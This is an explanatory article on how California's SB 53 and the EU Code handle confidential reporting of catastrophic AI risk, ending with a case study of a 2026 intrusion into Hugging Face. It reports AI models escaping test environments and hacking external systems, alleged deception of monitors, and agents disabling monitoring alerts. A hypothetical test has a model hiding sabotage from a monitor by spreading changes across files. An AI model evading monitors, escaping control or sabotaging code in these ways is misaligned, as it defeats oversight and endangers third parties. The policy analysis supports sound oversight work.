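# Confidential submission of catastrophic risk assessments to governments

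## What developers send to governments in private, and why

Some laws require the companies that build the most capable AI models to send findings about catastrophic danger to a public authority in confidence. The public ordinarily does not see these findings. Under California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which the governor signed in September 2025, large developers send the state's Office of Emergency Services (OES) periodic summaries of the risks from models they use internally. In the European Union, developers that have signed the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI give a Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises them.

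The ideas behind these duties predate them only slightly. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, April 2024) proposed that developers report safety information to governments, and some of it to one another and to outside experts. That September, Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed SB 1047, a much broader bill than SB 53, and asked three experts to lead a working group on what the state should do instead. The group's report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, June 2025), recommended a "trust but verify" approach that draws on what developers know about their own technology and makes sure that somebody else can check their claims. The legislature cited the report in the opening findings of SB 53.

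### Frontier models and training compute

A foundation model is an AI model trained on a broad body of data and usable for many different tasks. Frontier models are the most capable foundation models of their time. Because "most capable" is hard to write into a statute, lawmakers have mostly used a proxy, training compute, which is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train the model.

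By a common rule of thumb, training a language model takes about six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training text. A model with a trillion parameters, all active on every token, that trains on 20 trillion tokens therefore needs about 6 × 10^12 × 2 × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^26 operations, just over California's threshold of 10^26. A model a tenth of that size, trained on the same text, needs about 1.2 × 10^25, which is well below California's threshold but above the EU's threshold of 10^25. The EU presumes that a model above its threshold poses systemic risk, its term for large-scale risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models.

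Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the count of computing operations includes the first training run and any later fine-tuning (further training on narrower material), reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) or other material modification. A developer that uses 9 × 10^25 operations on the first run and 2 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning has a frontier model, though neither stage would have exceeded the threshold alone.

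Bommasani and colleagues thought training compute was useful mainly as an easy first filter. A developer can estimate it before training begins, and whoever runs the data centre may be able to check it. But it predicts danger poorly. Better algorithms keep lowering the compute needed for a given ability, and developers can also make a model more capable by using more computing power when people run it, which training compute doesn't include. EU regulators may also consider other factors, such as how many businesses use the model. California's legislators added a revenue test, so that only developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must send summaries. Bommasani and colleagues had warned against ordinary measures of company size, because small firms such as the Chinese company DeepSeek can build influential models. The legislators partly acknowledged this in the text of the law,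 noting that smaller companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risk and need further legislation.

### What a risk assessment consists of

California defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escaping human control.

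An assessment of such a risk begins with tests of what the model can do. Bommasani and colleagues noted that OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists in 2025, and that OpenAI warned in April of that year that its models were close to giving novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. Developers often run these tests on a "helpful-only" version of the model, without the usual safety training and filters, because a model that refuses to answer a question may still be able to answer it.

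The assessors then judge the safeguards: the filters on what the model will produce, the software that monitors it, and the limits on who can use it and for what. The best evidence comes from people who try to break them. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) describes how David Rein of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor and secure its internal AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities.

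*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) proposes that reports on models used inside a company address two threats, the model acting on its own and an employee misusing it. For each threat, the report should cover means, motive and opportunity. In the model's case, means are its abilities. Evidence of motive comes partly from "honeypot" tests, staged situations in which the model could misbehave and seemingly get away with it. Opportunity depends on which systems the model can reach and how closely people and software watch it there.

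The last part of an assessment is a conclusion about whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Developers often make this judgement without being sure of the facts. In May 2025, for example, Anthropic put stronger safeguards on Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. Under SB 53, the developer also chooses the standard. Delaney and colleagues point out that the law requires companies to describe a plan for managing risk and to follow it, but sets no minimum for the plan. An official therefore learns little from the word "acceptable" without also having the threshold and the test results.

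### Internal use and release

A company releases a model when it lets outsiders use it. Internal use is the company's own use of the model, whether or not it is ever released, and nearly always starts earlier. OpenAI had GPT-4 for about six months before the public did. Anthropic's staff had an early version of Claude Mythos Preview from February 24, 2026, six weeks before the company announced the model. At the announcement, Anthropic gave access only to a small set of partners working on cybersecurity.

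Internal use can be riskier than release. Staff may work with versions that lack the usual filters, and the model may have access to the company's training systems, its security controls and the model's own weights. Charnock and colleagues worry especially about models that do AI research, since a faulty or compromised one could corrupt the training data of its successors. A model already sold to the public can also do this, so they define internal deployment by how sensitive the work is rather than by whether outsiders have access to the model.

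When a developer releases a model, it commonly publishes a system card, a document that describes the model's abilities, the tests its makers ran and the safeguards they added. California requires a public report at release and accepts a system card as that report. A model that stays inside the company triggers no such report, so a private submission may be the only account of its risks that anyone outside receives.

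### One test result, two documents

A hypothetical case shows how the two kinds of document might differ. A company uses an unreleased model to write code for its own training systems. Its safety team runs 40 trials on different tasks, telling the model each time to slip a harmful change past the monitoring software. The monitor catches 37 attempts. In the other three, the model spreads the change over several files, each of which looks harmless. The team adjusts the monitor and reruns the trials, and one attempt gets through. Management decides to keep using the model and to have people review more of its code.

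A company might truthfully publish that it tested its monitoring system against sabotage attempts, that the system caught most of them, that engineers have since improved it, and that the remaining risk is low. A member of the public still could not tell whether "most" meant 37 in 40 or 21 in 40.

The company might send an authority both counts and an explanation of how the model hid its changes. It might add which training systems the model can alter, how many hours it runs unattended, what share of its code a person reviews, and why management thought one miss in 40 was tolerable. But Charnock and colleagues observe that neither SB 53 nor the EU Code specifies what information about internal deployments a developer must disclose, so a private submission can in principle contain as little as the public one.

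### Reasons for keeping it private

Developers can most easily justify withholding the method that beat the monitor, since it would help anyone who wanted to do the same. Delaney and colleagues similarly argue that a public description of defences against disloyal employees would show people how to get round them. They would put that material in a confidential annex and summarise the rest in public. Charnock and colleagues add that a misaligned model, one whose goals differ from its developer's, could exploit the same information.

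The security argument justifies little secrecy if Bommasani and colleagues are right. They hold that developers can publish general facts about risks without harming security, especially where other models have already shown the same risk. They think only concrete vulnerabilities need careful handling, with early notice to whoever can fix them. They also doubt that secrecy works as a long-term defence, given the experience of computer security. In the invented case, their view would justify withholding the trick with the files, at least until the monitor reliably catches it, but not withholding the number 37.

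Trade secrets are a separate reason for confidentiality. If a company reported how it divides its computing power, rivals could learn of a new training run long before release. Charnock and colleagues fear that news of a large shift towards internal research would push competitors to speed up their own. Kolt and colleagues proposed sorting information by who would receive it. Details of how a developer builds its models would go only to government. Test results, incidents and safeguards would also go to independent experts and to other developers that submitted their own reports. Kolt and colleagues admitted that the two categories overlap, because a new technique for making a model safer may also make it a better product. Bommasani and colleagues likewise saw little risk in giving sensitive commercial information to government, assuming the government can keep it safe. That is a large assumption,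 because one office would hold the secrets of several competing companies.

Another reason for confidentiality is candour. Kolt and colleagues warned that a company may fear damage to its reputation, or a lawsuit, if it reports a weakness. A duty to hand over the results of safety tests could even discourage some developers from testing rigorously. Confidentiality helps protect a company's reputation, but it does much less to ease the fear of a lawsuit, because the government itself may bring the case. As a separate remedy, Kolt and colleagues proposed a "safe harbour" that would protect companies from liability arising from what they report. Charnock and colleagues concede that no channel can remove the chance that a regulator will dislike what it reads. Whether privacy produces frank reports therefore probably depends on what officials are allowed to do with them.

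California's lawmakers gave two explanations for keeping risk assessments confidential. In the text of SB 53, the Legislature said the documents might contain information that could endanger the public or hamper the response to an incident if released. That finding does not mention trade secrets. An earlier version of the bill had put risk assessments of internally used models under the public disclosure rules. *SB 53* (2025), the bill analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, lists the switch to confidential submission among several changes that narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns". Both explanations may be accurate, but the second shows that the private channel was also a concession to the bill's critics.

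### Why a government wants the information

The developer learns of a danger first because it trains and tests the model, and for weeks or months it may be the only organisation that has the model. Kolt and colleagues noted that lawmakers had often been caught off guard as a result. Early drafts of the EU's AI Act, for example, did not deal with foundation models.

Bommasani and colleagues drew a warning from the oil industry. Between the 1960s and the 1980s, energy companies modelled global warming with considerable accuracy while telling the public that the science was uncertain. The group explicitly did not attribute the same motives to AI companies, but was concerned about what happens when an industry knows much more about a hazard than anyone who might act on it. By November 2026 the hazards were less speculative. AI models had by then found and exploited unknown software flaws and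 gained unauthorised access to external databases, according to *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026).

The oil example supports disclosure in general better than it supports private disclosure. If the oil companies had given their forecasts to a ministry in confidence, scientists and journalists would still have lacked them. Bommasani and colleagues preferred publication in most cases, because citizens, journalists and academics are often the first to notice harm from a technology and governments have few people to look for it. They accepted disclosure to a government agency alone for some purposes, such as sensitive commercial information. When only officials receive a document, they have to do work that other readers would otherwise share. Kolt and colleagues wrote that governments need the ability to protect the information, the technical skill to understand it, the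 legal power and resources to respond, and enough independence to do so impartially. They expected governments to need significant time and talent to acquire all of these.

### Four questions

Any duty of this kind can be compared with the others by asking the same four questions.

- **What does the developer send?** A full assessment with test results allows an official to disagree with its conclusion. A one-page summary may not.
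- **When does it send it?** Kolt and colleagues left open whether the trigger should be a date or a level of capability. A report that arrives every three months can miss a model's whole period of internal use, if that period lasted six weeks.
- **Who may read it?** The answer covers the officials with access, the other agencies and legislators to whom they may pass it, and whether a member of the public can obtain it through a public-records request.
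- **What may the authority do with it?** It may have the power to ask for more, to order changes or to impose a fine, or it may only be able to file the document.

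## California: summaries of risk from models used inside the company

A single sentence of SB 53, section 22757.12(d) of California's Business and Professions Code, requires a large frontier developer to send OES a summary of "any assessment of catastrophic risk" from internal use of its frontier models. The developer must do so every quarter or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. The requirement took effect on January 1, 2026. How much the state learns from these summaries depends largely on definitions elsewhere in SB 53 and on provisions the law lacks.

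### Which developers owe summaries

California law requires only large frontier developers to submit summaries of risk from models used inside the company. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained a frontier model or begun training one. It counts as large if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding calendar year. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents, which the law limits to a few serious events, such as a loss of control that injures someone.

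Affiliates include any company that controls the developer or shares an owner with it, so a laboratory with almost no sales counts as large if its parent company has enough revenue. The definitions don't depend on where a company is based, and they apply from the start of training, well before release. The revenue test uses the previous calendar year, so a company whose revenue first passes $500 million in 2026 becomes a large frontier developer on January 1, 2027.

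Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, cited outside estimates that only a handful of models had crossed the law's compute threshold, including recent ones from OpenAI and xAI, and expected other major laboratories to follow soon. The state's Department of Technology must advise the Legislature every year, starting by January 1, 2027, on whether the law's definitions still fit. An earlier version of the bill would have let the Attorney General update the definition of a covered developer by regulation, but under the final law only the Legislature can change it.

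### Which risks a summary covers

A summary covers only what California counts as catastrophic risk, which is the risk of a single incident causing more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve a model helping with weapons, escaping control, or committing a cyberattack, murder, assault, extortion or theft without meaningful human oversight.

The condition about human oversight seems to exclude a cyberattack in which an employee directs an internal model step by step, however much damage it does, because the employee is supervising the model. The July 2025 version of the bill was broader. As the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described it that month, it covered models able to "conduct or assist in" a cyberattack, and it counted harm from a scheme or course of conduct as well as from a single incident. Under the final text, a model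 that stole $100 million from each of 11 banks in unconnected thefts might not meet the $1 billion threshold, which applies to a single incident. However, the final text has a lower casualty threshold than the July version, which required more than 100 casualties.

The law excludes some risks. Information from a model doesn't count if the public can find it in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model. A developer could therefore leave a biological risk out of its assessment if it concluded that textbooks already contain the information. The law also excludes lawful activity of the federal government, and harm from a model combined with other software if the model didn't materially contribute. A fall in a company's share price doesn't count as property damage. The act also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract, which could matter to a developer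 doing secret work for the government.

SB 53 does not define internal use. It defines deployment as making a model available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software, excluding access given mainly for development or evaluation. Internal use is presumably anything else a developer does with a model, but it is unclear whether testing a model counts as using it. The definition of catastrophic risk covers the development, storage, use and deployment of a model, while the duty to send summaries covers only internal use. An assessment of how easily thieves could copy stored model weights might therefore never reach OES, even though the theft could lead to a catastrophe. The duty still applies to models already on sale for as long as staff use them.

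### The schedule and the word "any"

A developer files every three months by default, but it may choose another reasonable schedule if it tells OES in writing. The law doesn't define "reasonable", expressly empower OES to reject a developer's schedule, or require anyone to publish the schedule. It also doesn't tie filings to events, such as the first day staff use a new model or the day a model gains access to the training systems. The developer must explain in its published safety framework how it reviews risk assessments before using a model extensively inside the company, but it doesn't have to send OES the results before that use begins.

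The word "any" may cover less than it seems to, because developers do several kinds of testing and may not call all of them assessments. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published to meet both SB 53 and the EU Code, distinguishes full assessments of systemic risk from "lighter-touch model evaluations" that the company may run from time to time. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for developers, similarly calls for lighter tests before a company gives more teams access to a model, equips it with new tools or uses it to run significant internal operations. Internal risk changes most at these moments. If a light test counts as an assessment of catastrophic risk, OES should receive a summary of it. If it doesn't, OES may receive summaries only of the full assessments, which METR's template calls for at least before release and after material changes.

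### A developer that assesses nothing

Read alone, subdivision (d) requires summaries only of assessments that exist. A developer that made none would have nothing to summarise.

The main safeguard against skipped assessments is subdivision (a), which requires every large frontier developer to write, publish, implement and comply with a framework. Under item 10 of the required contents, the framework must describe how the developer approaches assessing and managing catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. If a company commits in its framework to quarterly assessments and skips one, it has broken its own framework, which is a violation even if it owes no summary under subdivision (d). If it claims to have done the assessment, it has also made a false statement about its compliance.

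This works only if the framework contains commitments. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that nothing in the law stops a company from announcing that it does "essentially nothing" about these risks because it thinks they are unimportant. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection read the bill in much the same way. It wrote in its September 2025 analysis that developers need only explain "whether and how" they assess, mitigate and manage catastrophic risks, and "whether" implies that a developer could answer that it does not.

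However, a judge might well find that a framework with an empty passage on internal use fails to comply. A company can hardly describe how it approaches assessing a risk if it never assesses it, and the Legislature told courts to construe the act liberally to achieve its purposes. But the company could avoid that dispute by making a minimal commitment, such as to carry out an assessment whenever its managers think one appropriate. It could also weaken an existing commitment if it published the new version with a justification within 30 days. The duty to send summaries is therefore about as strong as the company's own commitment to assess.

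The law doesn't require a developer to report that it made no assessment in a quarter, so when OES receives no summary, it cannot tell whether the company had nothing to summarise or ignored the deadline.

### What a summary must contain

The law does not specify what the confidential summary must contain. By contrast, the public report that a large frontier developer issues with each new model must summarise the risk assessments, their results, the involvement of outside evaluators and other steps taken under the framework. A developer could therefore lawfully tell OES less about a model in private than it later publishes.

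Cal OES's portal page, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, repeats the statutory sentence and adds no guidance on what to include. The only regulations SB 53 expressly authorizes OES to make concern incident reporting. OES could still publish a recommended template, and companies that wanted good relations with the office might use it, but they would not have to.

### After a summary arrives

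Developers submit summaries through a secure portal on the website of the California Cybersecurity Integration Center, the unit of OES that coordinates the state's cybersecurity work. Developers and the public use the same portal to report incidents.

OES must take "all necessary precautions" to protect reports about internal use from unauthorised access and to limit them to personnel with a specific need to know. The provision doesn't specify whose personnel, so OES might be able to show a summary to a specialist at another agency, or it might have to keep the document among its own staff. The law doesn't provide for sending summaries to the Attorney General, the only official who can enforce the duty.

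The law also exempts the summaries from the California Public Records Act, so a journalist or researcher can't use the Act to obtain one. California's constitution requires the Legislature to justify such limits on public access with a finding. In SB 53, the Legislature used a one-sentence finding to cover summaries, incident reports and employees' reports of wrongdoing together, on the grounds that disclosure could endanger the public or the response to an incident. It gave no separate reason for withholding routine summaries, which might not describe any incident or vulnerability.

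Incident reports are confidential too, but OES has more to do with them.

| | Internal-use summary | Critical safety incident report |
|---|---|---|
| Who must file | Large frontier developers | All frontier developers |
| When | Every three months or on the developer's own reasonable schedule | Generally within 15 days of discovery |
| Contents listed in the law | None | Date, reasons the event qualifies, short description, any link to internal use |
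| Duty of OES to review it | None stated | Yes |
| Power to pass it on | None stated | To the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies |
| Yearly OES report | None required | Anonymised and aggregated, from January 1, 2027 |
| Public Records Act | Exempt | Exempt |
| Federal substitute | None | Possible, if OES designates one |

The most important difference is probably that the law doesn't expressly allow OES to pass summaries on. The subdivision that allows OES and the Attorney General to share documents lists incident reports and employees' reports, while the next subdivision, on public records, lists both of those and the internal-use summaries. Courts often infer from a contrast like this that the omission was deliberate, in which case OES is not allowed to send a summary to the Governor even if it describes something alarming. On the other reading,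 the Legislature had no need to authorise sharing that an agency could do anyway, and officials elsewhere in government could have a "specific need to know". The law supports either reading, but OES's lawyers may prefer the cautious one because the summaries contain the secrets of companies that could sue.

OES may read the summaries it receives, but it has no duty to review them. In practice, a busy office will put required tasks ahead of optional ones, and OES could leave every summary unopened without breaking SB 53. The yearly report to the Legislature and the Governor need only cover incidents, so lawmakers could reach the end of 2027 without learning how many summaries the state had received, though nothing in the act expressly forbids OES to publish a count.

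SB 53 also does not give OES the power to question a developer about its summary, demand the full assessment, or order a company to stop using a model. If a summary describes a serious risk, the company must take whatever steps its own framework promises. ARI objects that the law does not itself require a company to reduce a risk, even after the company has identified it.

A developer that uses the federal substitute in the last row of the table would still have to send summaries, because the substitute covers only incident reporting. OES may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident reporting standards are substantially equivalent to California's or stricter. A developer that declares its intention to follow the federal rule then complies with "this section", which means section 22757.13, on incidents. The duty to send summaries is in section 22757.12.

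### Penalties and false statements

A large frontier developer faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, if it fails to transmit a required document, makes a prohibited false statement, fails to report an incident or breaks its own framework. Only the Attorney General can bring a case. If each missed summary is one violation, a company that skipped a full year of quarterly filings would face at most $4 million in penalties. That is 0.8% of annual revenue for a company just over the $500 million threshold, and a far smaller share for the largest developers. The bill set the maximum at $10 million per violation until it was amended in September 2025.

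The ban on false statements has no exception for confidential documents. It forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how the developer manages it, unless the statement was made in good faith and was reasonable in the circumstances. A summary could break the rule even if every sentence in it were true, for example by reporting that a monitor caught nearly all sabotage attempts in a test but leaving out that every attempt it missed gave the model access to the company's training systems.

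The rule may also encourage short summaries. The law requires no particular contents, and a developer that writes two vague paragraphs makes fewer statements that could turn out to be false than one that sends ten pages of test results. The exception for good faith reduces this incentive without removing it.

The Attorney General could also learn of a misleading summary from an employee. SB 53 protects staff responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they tell the Attorney General or a federal authority about a violation. That group probably includes many of the people who write the assessments. The September amendments removed contractors from it, so an outside tester who saw a company misreport the results would lack this protection.

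### One year of filings

Larkfield, an invented developer, trained its first frontier model, A, in 2026. It earned $450 million in 2025 and $700 million in 2026, so it becomes a large frontier developer on January 1, 2027. It keeps the default interval of three months and counts from that date, which is reasonable, though the law doesn't fix a starting point.

| Date in 2027 | What happens at Larkfield | What it must publish or send |
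|---|---|---|
| January 1 | It becomes a large frontier developer | A safety framework on its website |
| January 18 | It assesses the risks of staff using model A | Nothing yet |
| March 31 | The first quarter ends | Summary of the January assessment, to OES |
| April 5 | It assesses a new model, B, before staff may use it | Nothing yet |
| April 12 | Staff start using B to write training code | Nothing |
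| June 10 | It releases B | A public report with summaries of its risk assessments and their results |
| June 30 | The second quarter ends | Summary of the April assessment, to OES |
| September 30 | The third quarter ends with no new assessment | Nothing, on a literal reading |
| October 20 | It discovers a critical safety incident involving B | An incident report to OES by November 4 |
| November 15 | It reassesses the internal use of B | Nothing yet |
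| December 31 | The fourth quarter ends | Summary of the November assessment, to OES |

OES receives the April assessment 86 days after Larkfield made it. By then, Larkfield has released B, which staff used for 59 days before release, and a report on the model has been public for almost three weeks. The confidential summary may contain details that the public report left out, but it arrives too late to influence what Larkfield did with B before release.

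Less frequent filing would lengthen the delay. If Larkfield had told OES that it would file every six months, OES would have received the January assessment after 163 days, or after 347 days on a yearly schedule. Only a court could decide whether either schedule is reasonable for a company that brings a new model into use every few months, and only if the Attorney General sued.

The report on October's incident follows a separate timetable, reaching OES within 15 days, and will count towards the office's next yearly report. The November reassessment may explain much better why the incident happened and whether it could recur, but OES receives it as a summary of internal-use risk, which the office has no stated duty to review or power to pass on.

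### How the assessments left public view

The July 2025 bill would have made Larkfield publish its assessments. The bill would have required a large developer to state in its public safety protocol how it would test the risks of internal use and how often, "specified in days", it would report on them. The developer would then have had to post any assessment on its website. It could have redacted trade secrets and security details, but it would have had to describe and justify each redaction as far as the reasons for secrecy allowed and keep the original text for five years.

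The September 5 amendments replaced the published assessment with a summary sent to OES. They also moved the schedule from the published protocol to a letter to OES. This second change has drawn less attention, but it means that outsiders no longer know when a filing is due and so can't ask whether it has arrived. Lawmakers could instead have protected sensitive material by allowing redaction, which they kept for the published frameworks and reports.

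The industry groups TechNet, the California Chamber of Commerce and the Computer & Communications Industry Association still objected. They told the Assembly committee that quarterly filings were unnecessary and warned that OES would need "ironclad safeguards" against criminals and foreign adversaries. The committee, however, thought the summaries particularly important because the most serious risks may appear well before release, when no public report exists.

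According to the Senate's floor analysis, the committee heard the amended bill on September 11, noting that some groups might not have had time to update their positions, and the Assembly passed it 45–7 the next day. Governor Newsom signed it on September 29.

### The dispute over verification

ARI calls SB 53 a good first step but complains that it provides no systematic way to check whether companies do what they promise. Enforcement would depend on press reports, tips from employees and the Attorney General's suspicions. The September amendments had removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, which was the bill's main answer to this problem. To support its criticism, ARI quotes the working group report that led to the law. In that report, Bommasani and colleagues wrote that "transparency alone is insufficient", citing the tobacco industry, and called for independent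 verification.

Supporters reply that disclosure lets other people do the checking. In its letter endorsing the bill, Anthropic told the Assembly committee that SB 53 applied "trust but verify" through disclosure and avoided the technical mandates of the vetoed SB 1047. It argued that without such a law, competition could push companies to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes. Anthropic's *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025) is right that companies can no longer abandon their commitments quietly, but as ARI points out, they can still do so quickly by publishing a new policy.

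Fortune (2026) reported in February that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of breaking its own safety commitments when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI had rated as a high cybersecurity risk. The group could make this accusation because it could compare a published framework with a released model. It could not have done the same for a model used only inside OpenAI, because only OES would have had the summary. The supporters' reply is therefore much stronger for the public parts of SB 53 than for the confidential one.

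Singer, Bateman and colleagues defend SB 53 more modestly in *Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie Endowment's November 2026 report on carrying out the law. They see it as a way to gather evidence while nobody yet knows which safety rules would work, because rules written too early could entrench bad practice. Companies design their own safeguards, and government bodies verify the results. But the report also finds that California must strengthen its capacity for evaluation and assessment, and make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. The researchers expect the state's early choices, such as how much detail to ask for in a framework, to shape its approach for years.

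By August 2026 OpenAI also wanted more than disclosure, and Fortune (2026) reported that the company had called for rules that go beyond reporting.

### What is known about filings in 2026

A developer on the default schedule, counting from January 1, would have sent three summaries by early December 2026 and would owe a fourth at the end of the month. There appears to be no public count of the summaries OES has received, or from whom, and the portal page doesn't give one.

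Developers' public documents do little to fill the gap. Under its framework, OpenAI decides at least every six months whether to update its European reports, but the framework gives no schedule for sending summaries to OES. The assessments it describes cover models released to outsiders, and internal models only "in some cases", in connection with the risk that a model gets round oversight. SB 53 mentions that risk as one example of what a framework must address. On its face, OpenAI's wording leaves out others, such as an employee using an unfiltered model to help make a weapon, although the framework's security chapter provides for screening staff and monitoring for insider threats.

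Anthropic's announcement of its compliance framework lists sabotage by AI and loss of control among the risks covered, but also gives no filing schedule. At the end of 2025, xAI (2025) published a framework stating that the company complied with SB 53. A new version (xAI, 2026) took effect on June 30. METR responded to the Californian duty by adding a section on internal-use risk reports to the November 2025 version of its template. The August version, based mainly on the EU Code, had no such section. These companies do not break SB 53 by keeping their filing schedules private, because the law requires only a letter to OES.

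Money and staff are also hard to trace. Before the bill passed, the state's Department of Justice estimated that it would need eight people and about $2 million a year to set up reporting, review incident reports, investigate and enforce. The Senate's analysis repeated those figures but gave no estimate for OES, even though the September amendments had just given OES the reporting work. The figures seem to date from the earlier version of the bill, in which incident reports went to the Attorney General. Rishi Bommasani, a lead author of the working group's report, told CalMatters shortly before the law took effect that its success would depend heavily on the resources of the agencies that enforce it. Michael Chen, who knows the law closely and helped write *Trust but Verify* while at Oxford, has since joined OES.

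## The 2026 Hugging Face intrusion and California's reporting rules

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing internally broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI itself disclosed the intrusion on July 21, and Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts soon after. Constantin (2026) noted in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that none of these events triggered California's SB 53.

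### Four kinds of critical safety incident

The developer is the first to judge whether an event is a critical safety incident. California's SB 53 lists four kinds, and only one of them can occur before anyone is harmed.

| Kind of incident | Harm required | The Hugging Face intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or copies them out | Death or bodily injury | No reported injury |
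| A catastrophic risk materialises | On the natural reading, more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage | Nothing reported on that scale |
| A developer loses control of a frontier model | Death or bodily injury | Loss of control, but no reported injury |
| A frontier model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour | None, but the model's conduct must demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk | Open to argument |

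A developer has 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it to OES. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police or a public safety agency.

The 24-hour rule applies only to events that already count as critical safety incidents. Suppose a developer loses control of a model that is now in a hospital's network. Until a patient is harmed, SB 53 does not require the developer to report this within 24 hours, unless the model also deceived the developer in the way the law describes.

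Both deadlines run from discovery, so a company that overlooks the warning signs can report later. OpenAI's own announcement came sooner than the 15-day limit would require a report. A developer that discovered a reportable intrusion on July 21 would have had until August 5 to tell OES. If it learned more after filing, it could amend the report but would not have to. Hugging Face, as the victim, could have tried the portal's public form, but OES does not have to review public submissions.

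### Why the intrusion fell below the threshold

*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state said the intrusion did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. The models carried out an unsupervised cyberattack and escaped their developer's control, both of which are kinds of conduct the law is concerned with, but the intrusion did not cause enough harm to require a report.

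The law's wording makes it difficult to argue that a small cyberattack by an uncontrolled model counts as harm from a catastrophic risk that has partly materialised. The law defines the risk by its size, and a risk of more than 50 casualties can hardly have materialised if nobody was hurt.

The rule on model weights wouldn't have required a report either. Even if the intruding models had copied a frontier model's weights, the developer would have had to report it only if someone died or was injured. In the same act's whistleblower chapter, the definition of a critical safety incident also includes a theft of weights that causes only property damage.

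That chapter also protects safety staff who warn the Attorney General of a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, whether or not an incident has happened. An OpenAI employee with reasonable cause to believe that the testing posed such a danger could therefore have reported it with legal protection, even though the company was not required to report anything.

The state's conclusion is least obvious for the deception category, which requires no injury. A model can escape a test environment, and so defeat the developer's controls, without deceiving anyone. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) quotes an allegation from the state's later lawsuit that OpenAI's models try to deceive the monitors watching them. But *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports another allegation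 from the suit, that OpenAI ignored obvious signs of an escape in the weeks before the attack. If the signs were obvious, the models may not have hidden their actions well.

The exception for tests is also narrow. It covers deception only in an evaluation designed to elicit it, so a model that deceived its developer during a test of some other ability could still cause a reportable incident. The developer would then have to decide whether the conduct demonstrated "materially increased" catastrophic risk. The law provides no way to measure that increase, which would leave a company that wanted to avoid reporting plenty of room to argue that it wasn't material.

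A later disclosure may fit the deception category better. According to Boone, OpenAI reported in early October that agents it had deployed internally were able to suppress its monitoring alerts and disable its monitoring. It is unclear whether the agents used deception, or whether their conduct raised catastrophic risk enough to qualify. Because incident reports are confidential, the public can't find out whether OpenAI filed one.

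### Whether it belonged in an internal-use summary

An event too small to report as an incident can still reveal a catastrophic risk. Large developers must periodically send OES summaries of their assessments of such risks. An assessment prompted by a harmless intrusion might therefore belong in a summary, but the intrusion itself would not have to be included.

Whether OpenAI owed a summary depends first on whether testing a model counts as internal use, which SB 53 leaves unclear, and then on what OpenAI assessed. In a statement quoted by Smalley, the company said it had published a detailed technical report and a separate independent report that it had commissioned. A report that only reconstructed the events at Hugging Face might not be an assessment of catastrophic risk. If OpenAI also examined whether similar behaviour could disable a power grid or a hospital system, the result would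 very probably be such an assessment.

On the default schedule, counting from January 1, a summary of an assessment made in August would have been due by September 30, 71 days after OpenAI's announcement. By then, OES could have learned more about the causes from it, but it would have come too late to serve as a warning.

An assessment from before July could have been more valuable. The state alleges that OpenAI went ahead with testing despite evidence that its protections could not contain the models. If the company had included that evidence in a spring catastrophic risk assessment, OES could have had a summary by June 30, three weeks before the announcement. It is not publicly known whether any such assessment or summary existed.

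The public can know what the law required and what OpenAI published, but not whether OpenAI sent OES any summary in 2026, whether a summary mentioned the intrusion, or whether an official read it. SB 53 imposes confidentiality on the state, not the company, so OpenAI could clear up most of this by publishing its summaries, but it does not appear to have done so.

### The subpoena and the lawsuit

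California Attorney General Rob Bonta could investigate without relying on SB 53. At the end of September, his office announced in *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) that he had subpoenaed the company as part of a formal investigation into the intrusion. Fifteen states also jointly demanded information from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office in *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. The European Commission put questions to both OpenAI and Anthropic.

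Smalley reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI answered the state's subpoena with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. OpenAI disputes the overall account and says it has engaged constructively with the Attorney General's office.

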